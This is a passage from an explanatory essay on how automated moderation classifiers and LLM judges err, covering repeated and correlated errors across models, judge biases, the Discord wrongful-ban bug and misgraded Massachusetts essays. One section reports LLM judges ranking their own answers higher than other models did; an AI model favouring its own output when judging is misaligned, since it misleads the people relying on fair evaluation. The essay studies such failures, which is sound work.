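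Nobody tallied these weaknesses in the human reviews, so the study can't support Kim and colleagues' claim that humans don't share them. Human reviewers also make unreasonable demands and overlook things. Twenty-eight comments praised the AI reviewers for inspecting the authors' code, which one expert admitted to rarely doing because it takes too long.

These weaknesses seem to follow patterns, so an editor who knows about them can check whether an analysis reported as missing is really missing, or ask a specialist whether a demand is normal in the field.

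### Unpredictable but repeatable

A classifier's errors can seem random, in that people can't guess which items it will get wrong, even if it gets the same items wrong on every attempt.

Let *p* be the chance that a classifier gets a particular item wrong on any one attempt. Its error rate is the average of *p* over all items. If it has just made an error and then judges the same item again, its chance of repeating the error is

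average of *p*² / average of *p*.

Suppose one classifier always fails on the same 5% of items and no others, while another has a 5% chance of failing on any item each time it runs. Both have a 5% error rate, but if they classify the same items again, the first will repeat all of its errors and the second only about 5% of them. The two may still look equally erratic to people who can't see what the first classifier's difficult items have in common.

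Few users would have predicted that AutoModerator's keyword filter would remove "entrenched", but it will do so every time. A trained classifier with fixed weights also normally gives identical posts the same score. Language models are less consistent because most choose their words partly at random.

Kelly and colleagues measured this by asking each question six times. Their results show how often a model would fail in all of four attempts, and how often it would fail in only some.

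| Model | Fails all four times | Sometimes fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.4% | 31.0% |

Once the most reliable model had failed a question, it had a better than 90% chance of failing it again. The weakest model was mostly inconsistent.

Users couldn't easily have predicted the repeatable failures. The models did no better on questions that all four human testers had solved than on those that only three had, although the way the questions were selected may have hidden a relationship. But the models often failed on the same version of a question as each other. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts.

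Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways. The rewording matters because repeating the same wording only exposes errors that vary between runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong. On those questions, about 85% of GPT-4.1's repeated runs agreed with each other on average, as did about 78% of the Claude model's, so agreement was a poor sign of correctness.

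People repeat their errors too, and some of those errors are just as strange. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday events. Asked about a cup of coffee that is on the table when somebody turns on the stove, 79% of people recognised that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of a stew. In a second group, people who got a question wrong were 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong when they saw it again, so inattention can't explain all the errors.

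Many models did poorly on the same kinds of question as people. Across categories of question, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the answers of the model most like them, though that model was right only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. The most accurate models, at 87% and 90%, resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes. Models and people may therefore share some strange errors, but the errors that remain as models improve will probably be less like people's.

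Some evidence seems to show that language models' errors don't repeat. Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026), in *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, had five models catalogue 87 old dissertations at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries. They conclude that human errors are often systematic, while the models' errors vary from record to record and are therefore harder to find and correct. In their main example, GPT-4.1 read the same title page three times and gave the correct date, 1759, in two records but 1770 in the third. One record also included an invented height of 22 cm, although the scans had no scale.

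But the researchers asked for a different file format in each of the three attempts, and the instructions are part of a language model's input. They don't report results from repeating an identical request, so the example shows sensitivity to wording rather than inconsistency on the same input. They also didn't measure human cataloguers' errors.

Kelly and colleagues provide stronger evidence of inconsistency, because they kept the questions and instructions the same and most of the models they tested still sometimes changed their answers. A moderation system that runs one model with fixed instructions can therefore produce both kinds of error. If someone posts an exact copy of a wrongly removed image, the system will probably remove it again, though a less reliable model might not. If the copy has a slightly different caption, or the operator has edited the instructions, the earlier mistake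 is much less useful for predicting what the system will do.

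## Why do errors repeat across cases and across models?

A classifier that misjudges one image may also misjudge others that share the feature that caused the error. Different models can make the same mistakes because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

### One mistake, many cases

In Boston University's *Computers are Poor Decision-Makers for Ill-Defined Problems* (2018), the computer scientist Sarah Scheffler argues that automated moderation repeats its errors, and she illustrates the problem with ten friends who bring food to a shared dinner. Some bring too much and others too little, so the total is usually about right. An algorithm that orders for everyone will be wrong in the same direction every time. The friends could adjust an algorithm they controlled, but a service with hundreds of millions of users won't change for a party of ten, and a guest who can't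 eat what it orders will go hungry at every dinner.

Suppose 10,000 posts quote a slur to condemn it, and all of them should stay up. If human moderators have an independent 10% chance of misjudging each post, they will remove about 1,000, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that a single classifier decides all 10,000 the same way, and has a 10% chance of misreading this type of post. The expected number of wrongful removals is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

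Real moderators are in between, because each has habits. If 100 moderators decide 100 posts each, and each moderator has a 10% chance of having a habit that makes them misread every post of this type, together they will usually remove between 400 and 1,600 posts. Real classifiers are also less uniform than the one in the example, since a small change in wording can change a verdict.

Scheffler suggests using a committee of algorithms, each with a different design, when the volume is too large for human review. A committee helps more when its members make different mistakes.

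### What a panel of judges is worth

If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). If all three err on exactly the same items, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and two of the judges are redundant.

For cases in between, statisticians use a formula from survey sampling. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. Averaging *n* judges leaves (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n* of a single judge's error variance, while averaging *m* independent judges leaves 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

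*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges (10 / 5.5). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is two here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label served as the reference. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of about 2.2 independent judges.

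The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the panel reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

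Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the right answer. If most people misread a sentence, a model that reads it properly is marked wrong.

The formula describes averages, and the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of any two, each pair errs together on 5.5% of items. The majority's error rate is 3 × 5.5% minus twice the share of items on which all three err, and that share could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. The majority could therefore be wrong on anywhere from 5.5% to 14.5% of items, compared with 10% for a single judge.

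Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point and notes that no vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can be right when every model is wrong. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and any mistake in the answer key would also show up as a failure by all 67 models.

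### Why different models share mistakes

The largest study of shared errors covers more than 350 language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and compared cases where two models were both wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

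Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. These features explain only part of the agreement. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

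Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two good students would also often pick the same one. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so these false errors would make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which may explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

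*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also found that models from different providers made the same confident errors on difficult science questions more often than chance predicts. The AI peer reviewers described earlier repeated each other more than people did, with an overlap of 21% compared with 3%.

If a moderation system can only choose "remove" or "keep", two models that are both wrong about a post must have given the same verdict. The 60% figure therefore doesn't carry over directly to moderation, where what matters is how often two models are wrong about the same post.

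Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models from the judge's own company often gained the most. Every judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

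Suppose the judge gets 80% of questions right and a weaker model gets 60%, and the weaker model fails every question that the judge fails. Both are then right on 60% of questions and wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both fail, the judge accepts another 12% of answers and reports the weaker model's accuracy as 72% instead of the true 60%. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, it would report about 51%. The shared errors therefore inflate the reported score, and without them the judge would underestimate the weaker model's accuracy.

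### When many gatekeepers use similar models

A person wrongly rejected by one human reviewer has a fair chance with the next, but that chance shrinks if every organization uses a similar model. To simulate this, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest.

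If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random to interview, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion is an error.

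Two of the researchers, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, argued in earlier theoretical work that shared screening can benefit applicants on average. Firms still have to fill their posts, so about as many people get jobs either way. When firms agree on whom they want, the favoured applicants get several offers and can choose the one they like best, whereas disagreement spreads the offers more widely and leaves more people with a job they ranked low.

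In a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, when all the firms used the same model. Shared screening also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model. Among the options that used models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, because they hired fewer of the best applicants. They did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their more correlated errors.

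The average in this argument leaves out everyone who didn't find a job. The argument also depends on a fixed number of jobs to fill, and content moderation has no equivalent. When several platforms wrongly ban the same person, nobody else gains a place, so I don't think the argument is very reassuring there.

### Biases that LLM judges share

LLM judges often compare two answers to the same question. Their verdicts can depend on which answer comes first, how long each answer is, or which model wrote it. If several judges have the same bias, a panel of them will have it too.

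Position bias has become much weaker in the newest models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers in 439 comparisons and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they resent the same prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 comparisons for two models from 2024, and 6 or lower for each of five models from 2026.

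Other recent tests still find a strong effect, but with older or smaller models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges saw each pair of English answers in both orders. They chose whichever answer came first both times in 18.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 2.2%. They also favoured the first answer in Urdu, Norwegian, Hindi and Yoruba. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared summaries of science articles from *The Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

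The summaries were also very similar because Zarei and colleagues had forced them all to about the same length, so the judges may have used position to break ties. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65% when the judges could answer "equal" and had to assess each criterion before deciding.

Length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may be better. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. It still won 57% afterwards, when the typical difference was about one word. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on medical questions and found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher among eight. But Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. This fits earlier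 evidence that LLM judges reward the extra content in long answers rather than length itself.

Ansari and colleagues mainly studied self-preference. They had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. To avoid penalising a model for writing good answers, they compared the rank it gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the marking criteria didn't reduce it, and revealing the models' names reduced it only slightly.

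A model can rank its own answers higher without favouritism, because the same error about a treatment can lead it to recommend that treatment and then give the answer a high mark. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know how often the models were right to rank their own higher. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. That model was given the article when judging, so it had less need to rely on what it had learned in training.

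Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. All eight had a position bias, but emotional language affected them most. When the better of two answers was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear.

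A bias can raise accuracy when it happens to favor the right answer. The typical decision model marked down answers with an invented citation, so adding one to the worse answer raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. A test that added citations only to worse answers would not have revealed the problem.

Decision models were more biased than the 2026 language models, but the same prompts tended to mislead both. Some altered answers changed nearly every model's verdict and others changed almost none, so a second model of either kind would often have made the same mistake.

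### Two kinds of judge, wrong in the same places

Decision models don write out any reasoning before they answer, so one might expect them to make different mistakes from ordinary language models. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September 2026 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using work such as learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The models applied a rubric, a list of criteria to be marked separately, and made 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which the researchers added in October. The language models were fairly cheap ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

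Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors that Jev made most confidently in each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is inevitable, since two judges that usually mark too low will often agree. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong mark on other items with the same criterion and human mark. On that basis, they would have expected only 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat Jev's errors. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

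More expensive models from the same three companies also made most of these errors. This limits what an operator can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. No cascade that used the cheaper language models as its second stage beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human marks to choose the confidence threshold. Cascades still saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

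The human marks may explain some of the repeated errors. Of Jev's 84 most confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had marked, and those people disagreed on 62 of the 72. The human markers may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' rubrics, which would make every judge depart from the human marks in the same direction. Some shared errors don't fit this explanation because they occurred where the human markers were unanimous.

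The two kinds of judge are also more alike than they seem. The Decider is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that Perplexity retrained to return probabilities. Perplexity's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three language models in the comparison, is from the same family. A model trained on another model's labels can learn its mistakes as well as its correct answers. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data, so we can't tell whether Jev learned from another model's labels.

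### Detecting errors that two models share

When two models disagree, an operator knows that at least one of them is wrong. When both accept the same false claim, nothing looks amiss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, a more general version of the earlier formula for two readers gives the share of false claims that both accept:

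*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Choosing a model from a different company may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Under the formula, the share of false claims that both models accept is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, but reducing each model's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

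Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five datasets. They took each model's verdicts from its written answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher between families than within them. Probes produced less false agreement than written answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

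The researchers also found a way to prove, without knowing any of the right answers, that models share some errors. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. This proves that they share at least 6 errors. The check misses the other 4 because at least one model accepts only the false claim, which looks the same as a correct answer to someone who doesn't know which claim is true.

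After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It catches the fewest errors when models rarely contradict themselves, which is when people are most likely to trust them. It also fails if the claims in a pair aren't true opposites.

To find the remaining errors, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both models accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. On the kind of data it was trained on, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time. On a new dataset, the figure fell to about 65% (guessing would give 50%), and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing. Using both models' internal activity worked no better than using one model's.

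The claims were short and fixed, and the models answered without reasoning first, so the error rates may not apply to current moderation systems. An operator could still adapt the check by asking two models separately whether a post breaks a rule and whether it complies. This would catch a model that answers yes to both questions, but not two models that consistently misread the rule in the same way.

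## What goes wrong in the steps around a classifier?

A classifier's wrong verdict does harm only when a person or another program acts on it. Ordinary software usually handles the steps in between, which include holding uploads, sending cases to reviewers, recording their decisions and restricting accounts. A fault in that software can turn a trivial mistake into a serious one, and testing the classifier alone won't reveal the fault.

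### Discord's wrongful bans

Discord is a chat service popular with video game players. In early July 2026, users complained that it had permanently banned them for posting harmless pictures. WinFuture's *Discord* (2026) lists chessboards, screenshots of spreadsheets, inventory screens from the game Minecraft, and the grey-and-white checks that image editors use to show transparency. One user said Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material, according to Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026).

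Discord's support team explained the bans in a statement on X, which donn reproduces in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. Discord's systems flag content by matching it against known harmful material. Because this sometimes produces false matches, a staff member was supposed to check each match while the system paused the user's uploads. A bug made the system ban the account instead and kept the ban in place even after reviewers cleared the image.

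The statement gives a figure of about 8,200 accounts from May until the week before, plus another 200 over the weekend of 4–5 July. Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected, but users on X added a note disputing this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

Discord hasn't described the bug any further. One possible explanation is that clearing an image was programmed only to end a pause. If the account had been banned instead, the reviewer's decision would have had no effect.

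### What Discord disclosed about the matching

The statement calls the method "similarity matching" but doesn't name the program, the database it used or how close a match had to be. Discord has at least two tools that fit the description. One is PhotoDNA, the industry's standard perceptual hash. According to Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, PhotoDNA converts an image to shades of grey, divides it into blocks and gives each block a number. It then measures the distance between the resulting numbers and those of known illegal images. Each company chooses how small the distance must be to count as a match. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes the other tool, a machine learning model that also compares images by similarity.

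If the program was a perceptual hash, false matches with grids were a known problem. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and hashes images of child abuse, described it in its 2022 annual report. People who sell videos of abuse advertise them with a preview image that shows many frames in a grid. The hashes of these previews are "notorious" for matching pictures of simple repeating patterns, especially when the grid is 7×7 or larger, probably because each frame is then so small that the hash captures little except the regular layout. Most companies that use the IWF's data leave out the grid hashes to avoid these false matches.

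Discord hasn't said whether it used such hashes. WinFuture, drawing on The Verge, instead offers the explanation that offenders lay grid patterns over illegal images to hide them from detection.

Neither explanation covers most of the bans. According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed about 200 of them to "grid-like images" and about 8,000 to "other benign images". Grids therefore account for only 2–3% of the known cases, although press coverage was mostly about chessboards. Nobody outside the company knows what the other roughly 8,000 images looked like.

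### The match was expected, the ban wasn't

Some false matches are unavoidable at this scale. If people uploaded 100 million images a day (an invented figure), a program that wrongly matched one image in a million would produce 100 false matches a day. Discord's total averages about 130 a day if the bans began on 1 May, and more if they began later. The matching may therefore have been very accurate.

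These users lost their accounts, but if the design had worked, they would only have been unable to upload pictures until somebody looked at the image. If the bans were spread evenly from the start of May and none ended early, the average one lasted about a month.

A stricter matching threshold would have produced fewer false matches, but each would still have led to a ban, and more altered copies of illegal images would have gone undetected. Fixing the bug removes nearly all the harm without reducing detection. Uploading one harmless picture known to match would have exposed the bug before release.

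The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists the case as harm caused by an AI system, while Dellinger notes that Discord seemed to avoid the term "AI". The label doesn't matter much here, because the same bug would have done the same damage with any classifier that made mistakes.

### Why it went on for weeks

Discord conceded that it "should have caught this sooner" but hasn't explained why it didn't. The cases were rare, involving about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users over two months. The evidence was also scattered. A reviewer who cleared an image had no obvious reason to check whether the account was working, and a ban in the account system was not unusual in itself.

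Yet the two records contradicted each other, since no account should stay banned over an image that a reviewer has cleared. Discord counted the affected accounts once it looked, so it probably already had the data it needed.

The bans that finally drew attention came at about 100 a day over a weekend, which is below the earlier average. But these users had all posted grids, so when they compared notes they could see a pattern and describe it in a sentence. The earlier 8,000 may have had nothing so obvious in common, and somebody banned over an unremarkable photograph can easily take it for an isolated mistake.

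Discord doesn't say how many of the 8,400 users appealed, or what replies they received. (On Facebook and Instagram, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often more AI.)

Discord had also had a warning. In January 2025, TechIssuesToday reported that users were waking up to permanent bans for breaking Discord's child safety rules, apparently triggered by an announcement about the game Marvel Rivals. Discord apologised and gave the affected users three months of its paid subscription, according to the site's Hillary Keverenge.

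### Misgraded essays in Massachusetts

A computer scores most of the essays in the MCAS, the test Massachusetts gives its schoolchildren each year. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the computer scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays incorrectly in 2025, or 0.19%. The state's education department attributed the errors to a temporary "technical issue" and hasn't said what it was.

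DESE also said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 school districts. This doesn't fit its total of 1,400 essays, which is nearly ten per district.

In mid-July, after the state had sent districts preliminary results and asked them to report anything odd, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed three essays that seemed to have the wrong scores. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread them and found that one was off by one point and another by two. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE says the issue was resolved in early August.

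The state already had people checking the computer's scores. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives every essay its first score and trained scorers read 10% of the essays as a check, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, both the computer and a person score every essay.

A 10% check has a 73% chance of missing any particular three essays (0.9³), so it is not surprising that nobody had reread the ones in Lowell. Across the state, however, a random check should have included about 140 of the 1,400. Those could have gone unnoticed because human scorers often disagree with each other and with a computer, and 140 unusual disagreements would hardly change the average among some 75,000 checked essays. A supervisor who looked only at overall agreement would see nothing wrong, although a 0 beside a 6 would startle anybody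 who looked at that essay. Or the fault may have changed scores after the check, in which case the check could not have found it.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for such important tests. That may be right, but a larger sample would help only if somebody followed up on individual disagreements. The size of the error also mattered, because if every affected essay had been off by a single point, the teacher would probably have attributed it to a difference of opinion.

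There may have been a second problem. According to ClassCloud, an education company's newsletter, Crocker-Roberge later read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the computer had deducted points from students who quoted the passage without quotation marks. A consistent deduction like this looks more like part of how the model scores essays than a temporary fault. The newsletter is weak evidence, though, and DESE hasn't mentioned such a pattern.

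### Confident errors never reach a reviewer

The 10% check in Massachusetts covers essays whether or not they were hard for the computer to score. Many other systems send people only the cases where the classifier's confidence is low, which is called routing by confidence. Discord has described a version of this in which, in 2023, staff reviewed anything that wasn't an exact match with PhotoDNA. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 24 April 2026, Discord (2026) wrote that it was expanding the volume of known abuse images it handled "fully automatically", which meant removing the content, acting against the account and filing a report with the American clearing house for such cases.

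This is hard to reconcile with the July statement that a staff member "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". Perhaps the statement referred only to inexact matches. The letter came a week before the month in which the wrongful bans began, and the bug might have sent inexact matches down the automatic path. Discord has said nothing that supports or rules this out. Its statement doesn't mention whether it reported any of the wrongly banned users to the clearing house.

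Sending reviewers only the posts a classifier is unsure about makes good use of their time, but it leaves the classifier's confident errors uncorrected. Suppose a classifier is confident about 90,000 posts and wrong on 1% of them, and unsure about another 10,000 and wrong on 30%. It makes 900 errors in the first group and 3,000 in the second. If reviewers read only the second group and correct 90% of its errors, the total falls from 3,900 to 1,200. Those 1,200 include all 900 errors from the first group, which even perfect reviewers would miss because they never see those posts.

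Sending reviewers only the uncertain posts works less well when the classifier is confidently wrong about something new. Suppose a change in slang moves 2,000 of the uncertain posts into the confident group, where the classifier is still wrong on 30% of them. The reviewers have a fifth less to read, which looks like an improvement, but uncorrected errors rise from 1,200 to 1,740.

Sending only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would have worked badly in Tan and colleagues' test of fake photographs, because the models were nearly always confident. If people had reviewed only the images for which a model rated its confidence below 6 out of 7, they would have seen at most 182 of the 1,400 images. The average model missed about 670 fakes, so at least seven in ten of those would never have reached a person.

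Exact matching also fails if somebody adds the hash of a harmless picture to the database by mistake. Every identical copy is then a perfect match, and an automatic system will act against everyone who posts one. Discord says in its letter that it adds hashes only when its own experts have validated them or when they come from trusted sources. The automatic system's accuracy therefore depends on a check that people made once, perhaps years earlier and at another organisation.

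### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

Even when a case reaches a person, the machine's verdict can influence the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a verdict without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

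| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mainly helped people to resist a wrong one. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare X-rays that had right suggestions with X-rays that had wrong ones, and don't show how the same radiologists would have rated them with no suggestion. Differences between the X-rays could explain some of the gap, though probably not all 60 points. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be from a good system, but that should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

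A moderator's task is different, and the size of the effect may be too, but the incentive to agree with the classifier is at least as strong. If 97% of its flags are correct, a reviewer who confirms every flag without looking saves time and is still right 97% of the time.

Automation bias also distorts estimates of a classifier's precision. The middle threshold in the first worked example produced 10,940 flags, of which 950 were correct. Suppose reviewers confirm all the correct flags and would recognise nine in ten of the wrong ones if they checked them properly. If they check every flag, they will wrongly confirm 999, and the classifier's precision will appear to be 18% rather than its true 8.7%. If they confirm half the flags without checking them, they will wrongly confirm about 5,500, and its precision will appear to be 59%. The platform would conclude that the classifier was fairly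 good, and might then train the next one on the reviewers' mistakes.

Automation bias doesn't explain the Discord case, because the reviewers correctly disagreed with the machine and the software ignored their decisions. Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer banning someone over a Minecraft inventory, and by Discord's account none did. In Massachusetts, automation bias could have weakened the 10% check if the scorers saw the computer's score first, but DESE, in describing the process, doesn't say whether they did.

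### When there is no valid score

Sometimes a classifier returns no usable result. The image file may be damaged, the vendor's server may be down, or a language model asked to answer "approve" or "remove" may instead write a paragraph about how difficult the question is. The surrounding program still has to handle the item, and its programmers may never have decided how.

When a post has no score, whether it stays up can depend on how a programmer wrote the comparison. Suppose one program removes a post if its score is above 0.95 and otherwise leaves it up, while another leaves a post up if its score is 0.95 or lower and otherwise removes it. The two programs treat every valid score the same way. But most programming languages can represent a missing number by a special value, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. The first program will therefore leave up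 every post with a missing score, and the second will remove them all.

Replacing a missing score with zero is no safer. In moderation, a zero means that a post is harmless. In an essay test, it means that the student wrote nothing worth a point. Such a default could explain the 0 out of 7 in Lowell, but not the two essays that were off by one and two points, and the actual cause is unknown.

Language models add another difficulty because their verdicts are text that a program has to interpret. A program that searches the answer for the word "remove" will delete a post even when the model has written "I would not remove this". Models also sometimes refuse to discuss abusive material, so the posts that matter most may be the most likely to get no verdict.

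Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations, and a model gives no usable verdict on 10% of the violations and 0.5% of the other posts. If the program treats a missing verdict as a pass, 100 violations stay up. If it treats a missing verdict as a violation, it deletes 4,995 acceptable posts. Sending all 5,095 posts to reviewers avoids both errors, and about one in 51 of them will be a violation, compared with one in 1,000 of all posts. Massachusetts DESE has chosen this option for its essays, so a person scores any that the computer can't.

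Sending items with invalid scores to human reviewers works as long as such items are rare, since even a little extra work causes long delays for a team near its capacity. When a vendor's server fails, every item arrives without a score, which is more than any team can review. An operator then has to choose between holding all new posts and publishing them unchecked. The better choice depends on the material. An hour's delay does little harm to a batch of school essays but would make a live chat useless.

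Test results can overstate a classifier's recall if developers leave out the items that received no valid verdict. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 violations and the model returns valid verdicts on 900 of them. If it catches 855, its measured recall is 95%. In a system that allows any item without a valid verdict, its recall in use is 85.5%.

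## Is a lower error rate enough reason to replace human reviewers?

In spring 2020, the pandemic led YouTube and Facebook to send reviewers home and let software make many of the decisions that people had made before.

### The experiment of 2020

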